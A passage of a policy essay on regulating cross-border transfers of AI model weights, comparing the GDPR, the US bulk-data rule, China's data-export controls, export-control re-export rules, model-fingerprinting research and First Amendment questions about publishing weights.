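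A company that uses covered suppliers, staff or investors must also run a compliance programme and commission an independent audit every year. It must keep its records for ten years. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 (which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A person who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies can apply for a licence to do what the rule otherwise forbids.

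### Chatbots that reveal bulk data

Two of the rule's examples concern AI systems that can reveal the bulk data they were trained on. In one, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health records of Americans. The chatbot can reproduce those records when users ask the right questions, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The Department of Justice treats this as a prohibited sale of data because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could extract the records.

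The other example involves an online gambling company's algorithm that was trained on personal identifiers and may reveal them. An American subsidiary licenses the algorithm so that its foreign parent can recover the identifiers. The Justice Department calls this evasion. If subscription access to such a model can count as a prohibited sale, selling its weights presumably would too.

In both examples, whether the rule applies depends on what the model reveals about people, as it does under the GDPR. But the American rule covers fewer models. A model that has memorised a few dozen private telephone numbers fails the EDPB's anonymity test but falls outside the American rule, because a few dozen people are too few and names linked only to contact details don't count as sensitive. The rule also excludes data lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, which includes much of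 what developers collect from the web. A model's dangerous abilities don't affect whether the American rule or the GDPR applies.

### China's controls on data leaving the country

China began requiring operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" in the country in 2017. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 set conditions for other companies that send personal information abroad. They have three procedures:

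- a security assessment, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews the export before it happens
- a standard contract with the foreign recipient, which the exporter files with the provincial authorities
- certification by an approved body

The security assessment is much like an export licence. Officials consider the purpose of the transfer, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the recipient's security and the destination's laws. The standard contract resembles the European one, except that the exporter has to file it.

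At first, a company needed an assessment if it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed this, and most companies now need an assessment for ordinary personal information only if they send abroad that of more than a million people in a calendar year. Between 100,000 and a million they can use the contract or certification, and below 100,000 they need neither. For sensitive information, such as medical records, they need an assessment for 10,000 people or more and a contract or certificate below that. The CAC also exempted some transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel or manage a company's staff. It extended approvals from two years to three and let free-trade zones list the data that still needs one of the procedures. Detailed rules for certification followed in January 2026.

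Exporting any amount of "important data" requires a security assessment. The term covers data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or altered it. This definition is vague enough to include almost anything, but since 2024 exporters have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them to or have published a description that fits it.

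Some Chinese authorities have extended these rules to training data. Beijing's free-trade zone made it one of five fields in its 2024 list of data that still needs a procedure before being sent abroad. The best evidence that the rules may also cover weights is a 2024 national standard on classifying data. Its criteria for important data include technical details, such as source code and important parameters, of items whose export China prohibits or restricts. The October 2026 draft on technology exports would restrict leading models, so their weights could meet that criterion.

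No published decision appears to have treated model weights as important data. If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) did so, a developer might need its approval to send weights abroad, as well as a technology-export licence from the commerce ministry. The CAC could make that change without a new law by publishing a description of important data that includes weights.

### Enforcement in the two countries

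The Justice Department gave companies that were trying to comply a 90-day break from civil enforcement, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client alert, *DOJ Data Security Program Task Force Update* (2025). That period ended in July 2025. More than a year later, Licata wrote that the programme had "largely remained inert" and had not yet led to a civil case. The department had estimated that the programme would need about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it.

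Companies were meanwhile paying to map their data and check their suppliers. Licata also reports that 33 data brokers told California that in 2025 they had sold or shared data with "foreign actors," a term that covers governments and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The disclosures would be an obvious place for an investigator to start, but they don't prove that the brokers broke the federal rule, because some sales may have taken place before April or involved too few people.

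Private plaintiffs have tried to use the rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in California that accuses Google of sharing users' sensitive information with the Chinese retailer Temu. The rule doesn't give individuals a right to sue, so the plaintiffs presumably have to show that the conduct also broke another law.

China has more of a record of applying its rules. By March 2025 the CAC had assessed 44 applications that involved important data and rejected seven. The applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325 of them for export. These figures leave out companies that export data without applying.

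The fashion house Dior was one of those companies. In 2025, Chinese police penalised its Shanghai company for sending customers' information to headquarters in France without using any of the three procedures. The police had started investigating after customer data leaked. A government that learned about an export of weights through a leak would be too late to stop the files from spreading.

### The American rule rewritten for weights

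If the Justice Department replaced "bulk sensitive personal data" in its rule with "the weights of a model above a capability threshold", most of the text would still make sense.

| Part of the rule | Bulk data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Number of people in the data | The model's score on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Forbidden recipients | Covered persons and the six governments | The same |
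| Prohibited deals | Selling or licensing the data to them | Selling or licensing the weights to them |
| Deals allowed with security measures | A covered supplier stores health records | A covered supplier stores the weights |
| Other foreign buyers | Must promise not to resell the data | Must promise not to resell the weights |
| Checks | Yearly audit of dealings with covered suppliers, staff and investors | The same |

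An American developer could not sell its model to a company in Shanghai, but it could employ a Chinese citizen in San Francisco without a licence, which would avoid the main difficulty of the deemed-export rule. It could also send a copy to a partner in Abu Dhabi if it added one clause to the contract. Under the diffusion framework, BIS would normally have refused a licence for that transfer.

That clause is much weaker for weights than for data. The Department of Justice only requires the buyer to promise not to resell the data, so the Abu Dhabi partner could give the weights to a friend in Beijing for free. It could also hire an administrator who lives in China and give them full access. Under the rule's examples, such a hire is lawful for data if the American company neither knew about it nor arranged it. If the partner broke its promise, the developer would have 14 days to report it after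 finding out. Someone with a connection of 10 billion bits a second could copy files the size of Kimi K3's more than 900 times in those 14 days.

The ban on sales also does not cover free transfers. In one of the rule's examples, an American researcher shares bulk genomic data with a colleague in a country of concern while they write a paper together. The Justice Department does not count this as a sale because no one pays for the data. If the same reasoning applied to weights, an American laboratory could give a dangerous model to a research partner in Shanghai. A developer could also publish the files, and the exception for public data would then let everyone else pass them on.

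The rule's threshold also poses a problem for weights, because it applies to the total that one American company gives to one foreign party. A broker could therefore sell 9,000 patients' health records to each of ten unrelated buyers and stay under the threshold, though splitting the sales to evade the rule would be a violation. This gap is tolerable for health records because each buyer gets only part of the data, but ten buyers who each received a tenth of a model's weights could put the file back together. A rule for weights would have to control any substantial part of the file, whoever receives it.

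Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by treating dangerous weights like genomes, so that no covered supplier, employee or investor could have access on any terms. But the annual audits apply only to companies that use the conditional permission, so withdrawing it would also end the audits. A developer could then keep its weights on a poorly guarded server in Texas without breaking the rule. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to apply the security requirements to everyone who holds the weights, including companies that never deal with foreigners.

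Hosted access is harder to cover because a model's answers don't contain its weights. Selling a subscription to a company in Moscow would therefore normally be lawful. Lawmakers could extend the reasoning of the chatbot example and prohibit subscriptions that a provider should know might allow distillation. Since developers know that distillation is possible with almost any model, this would amount to a ban on serving covered persons. It would still be much narrower than the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which applied to foreigners everywhere. Providers would have to check where customers are based and who owns them, and false accounts would remain a problem.

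The civil penalty would also need changing, because it depends on the price. A developer that licensed a model to a forbidden buyer for $20 million could face a penalty of $40 million. If it provided the same model for $1, the maximum would be $368,136 before adjustment for inflation, though the danger would be no smaller.

The rule could also be challenged in court. The Justice Department issued it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict the export of "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exception. The department limits the exception to expressive material, not technical or functional data. Weights look functional, but a developer could argue that they are expressive. A statute written for weights would avoid that argument, but it could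 still be challenged under the constitutional right to free speech.

### Adding a review before the transfer

The American rule lacks a way to review transfers to friendly countries, and China's security assessment could supply one. A developer that wanted to send weights to Abu Dhabi, for example, would first submit the contract, the site's security arrangements and a description of who could access the files. Officials would also consider whether the host government could demand a copy, and could then refuse the transfer or approve it for a single named site.

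Reviewing every customer database this way would be impractical, which is one reason China raised its thresholds. It might be manageable for model weights, because few companies train the most capable models and those companies need relatively few foreign sites. But the three-year approval would be too long. A recipient could change owners or lose its best security staff within months, so the developer should have to report such changes, and officials should be able to order the developer to cut off the recipient's access.

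The combined rule would keep the GDPR's reliance on contracts, audits and records but drop individuals' rights to ask for their data, object to its use and complain to a regulator. Dropping these rights would matter little for proliferation, because a future victim of a cyber attack can't exercise comparable rights over a model's weights. The GDPR itself would still require developers to honour these rights for anyone whose data a model had memorised.

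Dropping adequacy is a greater loss. The Commission approves countries after examining their laws, while the Justice Department lists six it distrusts and lets data go to nearly all the others under contract. A blacklist treats a country with no inspectors and weak counter-intelligence the same as Britain until its government does something hostile. The review before each transfer would make up for this only if officials examined the country as well as the company.

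### Trade protection and divided networks

Critics object that governments can use security rules to protect domestic companies. CCIA (2024), a trade group for technology companies, objected to the breadth of the draft American rule, whose definition of "access" includes both logical and physical access. CCIA's members would have to pay to comply, so Licata, who supports the rule, provides better evidence for the critics' objection. Licata describes recent decisions by the US communications regulator on drones, routers and other equipment. The concern was mainly about Chinese manufacturers, but the restrictions apply to all foreign-made products unless the maker meets conditions that include moving production to the United States.

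Europe also restricts some transfers of non-personal data abroad. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes these restrictions partly to the race to develop AI and to a wish for digital sovereignty.

A rule on weights could serve the same purpose. If an American developer can't license its weights to a cloud company in Warsaw, Polish customers have to buy hosted access from the developer or its American partners, and the revenue goes to the United States whether or not the model is dangerous. Lawmakers could limit this by basing the threshold on tests for specific dangerous abilities, publishing the reasons for refusals, and lifting the control when equally capable weights are freely available elsewhere.

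The other objection is that such rules divide the world into separate networks. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, reports that DeepSeek has 89 per cent of the market in China and a dominant share in countries under Western sanctions, such as Russia and Cuba. Data laws didn't cause all of this, since American companies had already stopped serving many of those users. But the figures are some evidence that people who are cut off from one country's models will use another's. A provider then loses the chance to notice when they misuse its model.

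Controls on weights can also work against controls on data. Christakis points out that an organisation can run DeepSeek's published model on its own servers without sending any data to China. If governments stopped a hospital in Lisbon from holding an American model's weights, the hospital could use the model only by sending patients' details to a hosted service, perhaps in the United States, and complying with Chapter V. The developer could avoid that data transfer by running the model on its own well-guarded servers in Europe, but would then have to export the weights.

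## Enforcement after the weights have left

Once a company has lawfully sent a model's weights abroad, the recipient can alter them, merge them with another model or sell them to a buyer the exporter doesn't know. Data-transfer law and export control both restrict what the recipient does next. Data-transfer law relies mainly on contracts, while American export law continues to apply to an exported item wherever it goes.

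### Duties that follow personal data

The GDPR's transfer rules also cover onward transfers, in which the first foreign recipient passes the data to someone else. Suppose a company in Sydney receives personal data for its own use under standard contractual clauses. It may share the data with a company in Kuala Lumpur only if that company accepts the clauses too or another listed ground applies, such as the explicit consent of the people concerned.

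The exporter keeps some responsibility after the transfer. If the recipient breaks the clauses, the exporter must suspend further transfers and can end the contract and demand that the recipient return or delete the data. If the recipient was working on the exporter's behalf, people harmed by the recipient's breach can claim compensation from the exporter. A recipient that uses the data for its own purposes is liable for its own breaches, and if both companies contributed to the damage, each is liable for all of it.

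Regulators can order a company to suspend a data flow or erase data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such orders work best on companies that have something to lose in the regulator's country. Christakis reports that DeepSeek at first claimed EU law did not apply to it. Italy banned its service within 72 hours, but a year later DeepSeek was still storing Europeans' data in China, and Apple and Google had declined a Berlin regulator's request to remove the app. In South Korea, where the regulator had already ordered another company to destroy its models, DeepSeek suspended its service, blocked transfers to another Chinese company and resumed the service within ten weeks.

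### What became of the largest fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposed the two largest fines for unlawful transfers. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States and ordered it to stop. Fortune (2023) reported that the DPC had not wanted to impose any fine until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) intervened. The order to stop was due to take effect in October, but in July the European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a new legal basis, so the transfers continued.

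Meta challenged the EDPB's decision in the EU's General Court. The case made little progress until February 2026, when the EU's top court ruled in a dispute over WhatsApp that companies may challenge such decisions. In *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, Newman (2026) reported that Meta's case could now go ahead, nearly three years after the fine.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 because engineers in China could view European users' data, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. According to the law firm Matheson, TikTok argued that the suspension could cost it more than €1 billion and force it to relocate thousands of employees. The High Court put the order on hold during the appeal. The judge, quoted in Irish Legal News' *High Court*, found the evidence of TikTok's losses robust, but "the possibility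 of harm to fundamental rights" far from certain. The Supreme Court upheld the stay in April 2026.

In June the High Court confirmed that TikTok had broken the law, but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension. TikTok can keep sending data to China in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). The article also reported that the fine remained in place, though the court issued a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June.

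Long appeals also delay payment. By February 2026 the DPC had collected €17.5 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the more than €4 billion it had fined large technology companies since 2020, according to Business Recorder (2026).

A court asked to suspend exports of weights might reason as the High Court did, because the exporter can document its losses while the danger is still only predicted. But a copy could escape within a few months, so a law on weights should probably keep suspension orders in force during appeals.

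### Re-export and the foreign direct product rule

An item of American origin remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations after it reaches Sydney. Sending it on to Kuala Lumpur is a re-export, which generally needs a licence if a direct export from the United States would have needed one. Passing it to another company in Australia can also need a licence. A company that re-exports the item without a required licence commits the violation. The original exporter is liable if it knew of the plan or helped, but not merely because its customer broke the rules.

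The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to items that foreign companies make with certain American technology, even if the items have never been in the United States. BIS used it in 2020 to stop foreign factories that relied on American tools from making chips for Huawei. The diffusion framework used the same rule to cover models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. In the text archived by AGORA, BIS treated the data centre as the factory and its advanced chips or servers as a "major component".

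The rule applied to sales anywhere in the world. Suppose a Paris company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in France. It would have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a company in Warsaw, and BIS would normally have refused, even though both companies were in the EU and neither was American. The Paris company could, however, have sold them to a company in Berlin under the licence exception for favoured countries.

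American officials would have struggled to investigate a sale between two European companies, but they could have cut off the seller's supply of advanced chips, which a developer might fear more than a fine. BIS lost this power over foreign-made weights when it repealed the framework in November 2026.

### Fine-tuned, compressed and merged copies

A recipient usually modifies a model. It may fine-tune the model for its own business, or compress it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. A controlled model would have remained controlled under the diffusion framework after either change, because neither lowers the count of training operations.

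The framework is less clear about merged models. An engineer can average the weights of two models with the same architecture, usually both derived from the same original, and get a model with some of the abilities of each. This takes very little computation and no further training. The framework's note on modified foreign models also covers "other techniques", which probably includes merging with a controlled model.

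A merger of two uncontrolled models is a harder case. Suppose two companies each take an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and privately add 2 × 10²⁵ more. Each stays under the limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ for additional training. If they merge their versions, the result contains 4 × 10²⁵ operations of private training, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the main threshold. The framework did not specify whether to add the two companies' training together. If it is counted separately, a group of companies could avoid the limit by dividing up the extra training and merging the results.

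Under an older test in American re-export law, foreign technology that incorporates controlled American technology is generally not controlled if the American part makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. An accountant can apply this test to a machine with American parts, but not to a model merged from two others, because every weight is a blend of both and nobody can say what share of the merged model's value came from either.

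### From Dublin to Sydney to Kuala Lumpur

Suppose an American developer's Irish subsidiary sends a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to a security company in Sydney. The model can complete a few dozen private telephone numbers, so the GDPR applies to its weights. The Sydney company fine-tunes the model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, compresses it, and sells a copy to a company in Kuala Lumpur.

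| Step | GDPR | Diffusion framework | US rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin to Sydney | Standard contractual clauses | Licence exception | Generally no licence |
| Changes made in Sydney | Still personal data if the numbers can be extracted | Still controlled | No entry for weights |
| Sale to Kuala Lumpur | Allowed if the buyer accepts the clauses | Licence needed, normally refused | Generally no licence |

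Under the GDPR, the Sydney company could lawfully sell a model that it had made better at hacking, provided that the buyer promised to protect the telephone numbers. The diffusion framework would have addressed the hacking risk, but its certification rule did not cover weights. BIS required only companies that received chips under the licence exception to certify that they would not pass them to companies based outside the favoured countries. The Sydney company would still have needed a licence to sell the weights, but it might not have known that American law governed a sale between Australia and Malaysia.

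A developer could write the duty into its contract and reserve the right to audit the Sydney company. That would help against an honest mistake. But if the company meant to hide the sale, an employee could carry the weights to Kuala Lumpur on a portable drive, and the company's network records would show nothing unusual.

A regulator can fail to discover where a large company stores its data, even while investigating it. The DPC examined TikTok's transfers for more than three years, while TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025, weeks before the final decision, the DPC learned from TikTok that the company had found some of the data on Chinese servers.

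### Recognising a copied model

If the Kuala Lumpur company offers its model to the public, the American developer can question that model and look for signs of its own. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test for this that works much as a teacher might catch pupils copying in an exam, by looking for unusual mistakes they share, since shared correct answers prove nothing.

The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. The investigator asks the suspect model these questions with the options rearranged four times, and counts how often it chooses the same wrong answer as the original. The investigator needs the original model's probabilities, which its developer has, but only ordinary answers from the suspect model. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

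Zhang and colleagues tried the test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of which were related through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the test found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 per cent). Four older methods found 7 to 19 per cent, but much of that gap came from differences in how the models were prompted. When the prompts matched, the best older method found about 82 per cent.

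A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for searching the whole market. If investigators tested 10,000 hosted models and five were illegal copies, they would expect to find four of the five but also wrongly flag about 100 others. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged models would be illegal copies. The test is more useful when a tip has already narrowed the search to a few companies. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it as the only basis for enforcement.

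Identifying the exact model that another was built from, its parent, is harder than identifying the family it belongs to. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 prompts and compared their most probable next words or word fragments. They tested five models that DeepSeek had built on other companies' published models. The true parent ranked in the top two of 33 candidates every time, but came first only once. When they removed the true parent from the list, a related model ranked first in all five cases, so an investigator without the true parent on the list could easily name the wrong model.

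Compression did not disguise the models much. Copies stored at 4 bits still overlapped with their originals by 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the most similar pair of different models reached 0.81. But Wu and colleagues found that models trained separately on the same data overlapped with each other slightly more than fine-tuned models did with their parents. That ranking is uncertain because there were only three pairs in each group. Even so, a developer who used the same public training data as another could appear to have copied the other's model.

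These tests mostly involve people who aren't trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner does not detect the questions or change the answers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for an owner who wants to avoid identification. These attacks completely defeated ten recently proposed methods while keeping the models useful. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method based on how models refuse requests, which the researchers tested on 76 derived models. However, somebody who wants a model for dangerous work has a reason to change that behaviour.

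Unlike a developer whose model was stolen, one that exports under licence can prepare each copy in advance. It could give each recipient a slightly different version, so that investigators could trace a leaked copy to the company that lost it. Recipients might remove these differences by training the model further or by comparing their copies. No test helps if the Kuala Lumpur company runs the model only on its own machines, where investigators cannot query it.

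### Smuggled chips and smuggled weights

Chip smuggling is a useful comparison because governments have caught some of the smugglers. The $160 million network that US prosecutors broke up operated from October 2024 to May 2025 and, according to Gomes, used false shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. If each chip cost $30,000, the network moved more than 5,000 of them. The smugglers needed warehouses, freight companies and payments, all of which left records investigators could follow.

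The smuggling network still operated for months, so even physical goods are hard to track. But breaking it up helped, because it stopped further deliveries. Smuggled chips also wear out, and each can be in only one place, so a missing chip leaves a gap in somebody's inventory. A company that sells an illegal copy of a model keeps its own copy, so nothing is missing, and the buyer needs no further deliveries.

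Software is a closer comparison to model weights. In July 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university from 2015 to 2021. The penalty may well make other software companies more careful, but the university had access to the tools for years.

Late enforcement is less useful for dangerous weights than for personal data. With personal data, a regulator can fine the company and stop the flow, which protects everyone whose data would have been sent next. If the Sydney company's sale comes to light after two years, officials can punish it and block its next sale, but the first copy may already have spread. BIS gave this reason for its strict licensing policy, writing that a terrorist group with the weights could gain "permanent access" to everything the model can do.

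The danger from an escaped copy declines over time because defenders repair the software flaws the model can exploit, and comparable models eventually become available elsewhere. Delaying a leak by two years is therefore worthwhile even if the model escapes in the end. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where a defence such as a vaccine can take years to develop and distribute.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and intrusion software

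The Sydney sale would be easier to prevent if Australia controlled the weights under its own law. Governments coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, which maintains lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, Australia, Japan, India, Russia and most EU countries, but not China, Israel or Malaysia. The arrangement is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Members agree on changes to the lists by consensus, and each then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license.

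In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer runs. The controls covered the systems used to create, operate or deliver such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, partly because anyone carrying an infected laptop abroad would then have been exporting a controlled item.

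The EU applied the new controls from the end of 2014. When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, security researchers objected that it would cover the technical information they exchange when reporting flaws to software companies. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to explain a weakness to a manufacturer in Korea. BIS shelved its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability reporting and cyber incident response. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

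Enforcement of spyware export controls was uneven. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015. That July, intruders published the company's internal files, which showed sales to governments including Sudan's, and Italy withdrew the licence the following year. In 2017, researchers found spyware from Germany's FinFisher group on a fake Turkish opposition website, and campaigners filed a criminal complaint in 2019. German prosecutors charged four of the group's former managers in May 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, but by then its companies were insolvent.

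In both cases, outsiders found the evidence. FinFisher's spyware had to reach its victims' devices, where researchers could obtain a sample. A company using a stolen model to search for software flaws would not have to give anyone a copy, so researchers would have less to find.

The existing control may already cover a few models. It applies to software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software, and a company that fine-tunes a model to write working attacks has arguably modified it for that purpose. The Sydney company might therefore need an Australian permit for its sale. A general-purpose model that can write the same attacks would probably fall outside the control, because its developer did not specially design it to write them.

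The history also suggests that a control on weights should protect defensive research from the start. The exemption would have to be narrower than the one for software flaws, because sharing weights hands over every ability the model has, while a flaw report shares only what the manufacturer needs to fix the problem. Researchers could exchange test results freely and study the model through hosted access, while the weights stayed under control.

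### Joint rules without every government

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can veto a change, and Russia has blocked many additions to the control lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some governments now coordinate outside the arrangement. In 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several others introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. BIS then waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls.

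Governments would have a reason to join a similar agreement on weights, because their companies could receive models more easily. The agreement would also make the Sydney company's sale an offence in Australia. Members would need to agree on which models to control and how to treat merged ones, or companies would re-export from whichever country had the weakest definition. They would also need to tell each other about refusals promptly, before a buyer refused in Sydney could try Tokyo.

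Gomes proposes a broader institution, with functions similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could not count copies of a model the way they count fuel rods, so Gomes would build the checks into the chips. The chips could log large training runs, limit unapproved work and confirm what they are running.

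That would address the weakness that contracts and export licences share, because a stolen copy still needs chips to run on. But the millions of chips already in use lack these features, a problem Gomes acknowledges. Both the United States and China would also have to take part. In 2026 each was still drafting its own controls, and China's developers could sell to buyers whom an American-led group had refused.

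## Weights that anyone can download

A developer that posts its weights on a public website lets anyone download them, including buyers whom export officials would have refused. Yet European law, the American diffusion framework and the Chinese draft all treat publishing a model more leniently than sending it to one foreign company.

| Rules | Sending weights to one foreign company | Publishing them for everyone |
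|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the weights contain personal data | Transfer that needs a legal ground | Probably no transfer, if the host is in the EU |
| Diffusion framework, above its compute threshold | Licence or licence exception | No licence |
| US rules since November 2026 | Generally no licence | No licence |
| Chinese draft, for a restricted model | Licence, automatic in some cases | Automatic licence |

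### A parish website in Sweden

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. One page mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. Prosecutors charged Lindqvist with several offences, including sending personal data outside the EU without permission, because anyone in the world could read the pages.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU Court of Justice held that Bodil Lindqvist had processed personal data by putting it on web pages, but had not transferred it to a third country. The pages did not go to anyone automatically, since a reader abroad had to connect to the internet and look for them. The Court also reasoned that if every upload counted as a transfer to every country with internet access, EU governments would have to keep all personal data off the web if even one of those countries lacked adequate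 protection. It did not believe lawmakers had intended that.

In *Lindqvist*, the Court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, and it ruled only on pages whose hosting company is established in the EU. Developers often use American hosts. In October 2026, for example, the French developer Mistral released the weights of a 1 trillion-parameter model on the American platform Hugging Face (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). If a model like that could complete private telephone numbers, uploading its weights to the platform might itself be a transfer that needs a legal ground. But *Lindqvist* suggests that the developer would not make a second transfer if somebody in Beijing then downloaded them.

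The rest of the GDPR still applies to publication. The developer needs a lawful basis for making personal data public, and a regulator could order it to take the files down. Article 17 also requires a company that must erase data it has published to take reasonable steps to inform other organisations using copies. The developer of a popular model would not know who most of those organisations are.

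The Court's concern about regulating the whole web barely applies to model weights, because few companies publish leading models. Lawmakers could define publishing weights as a transfer without affecting parish websites, but this rule would still not cover a dangerous model that contains no personal data.

### The exemption for published technology

American export regulations, the EAR, explicitly exclude published technology and software, with a few exceptions. BIS can't require a licence to send excluded material to China, or issue the kind of letter it used against Anthropic in June 2026. Under section 734.7, technology and software are published once the public can obtain them without restrictions on passing them on, for instance from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. A release to selected people doesn't qualify, so Meta had not published LLaMA when it gave the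 weights to individually approved researchers in 2023.

The diffusion framework applied this exemption. BIS wrote that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The exemption had little effect at first, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, less than half the framework's threshold. But if BIS had refused to let a company send a closed model to one customer in Warsaw, the company could still have published the same files for anyone to download, without a licence.

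BIS can narrow the exemption, and has done so for some files that work as tools. Since 2020, a file that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun has remained controlled even after someone posts it online. BIS took a milder approach to encryption. For years, anyone who published encryption source code had to email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency, but did not have to wait for a reply. BIS dropped this requirement in 2021 for code that uses standard cryptography.

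The Chinese draft resembles the old encryption rule. The commerce ministry (商务部) plans to exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model would report the release and receive an automatic licence. The ministry would treat work on international standards and joint research abroad the same way, and give further help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Technology on the prohibited list, such as AI-driven generation of malicious code, presumably could not get an automatic licence, though the ministry does not say so explicitly in its answers.

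The licence would give Beijing a procedure that it could later tighten. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that the government is allowing open releases for now but making clear that it can stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that when President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in July 2026, his next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

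### Whether weights are speech

A US law that required a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the encryption dispute of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts the lawsuit that followed. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on narrower grounds. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. It expressly declined to rule on object code, the version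 that computers run.

The panel also objected to the licensing procedure because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no adequate way to appeal to a court. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but it never ruled because the government let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

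In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. Courts could therefore accept that model weights are speech and still uphold restrictions on publishing them.

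Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech, because their main function is to control what a machine does. Rozenshtein borrows the example of a padlock from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing over a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make it speech. Comparing weights with source code supports the argument. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which programmers could read. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, printed with one character for each and 5,000 characters to a page, would fill 560 million pages, and no reader would learn anything from them.

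Researchers do analyse weights with software and share what they learn about how models represent ideas. Rozenshtein responds to the related argument that weights are scientific data by saying that people mainly use them to run models, which seems right for most downloads. Rozenshtein also allows for exceptions, such as someone who posts weights to protest AI regulation. Even then, the government could restrict the posting if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and the restriction went no further than necessary.

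Another Lawfare essay argues that large language models are "pure speech" because they are made from human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. The essay limits its argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model is protected only as scientific data. On that view, the government would have the most freedom to control specialised biology models, which are among the most worrying.

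In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes that legislators include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, without waiting for courts to settle whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required censors to decide within a short, fixed period. If they wanted to ban a film, they had to go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court had to rule promptly. In other cases, the Supreme Court has required clear criteria so that officials can't refuse permission to people they dislike.

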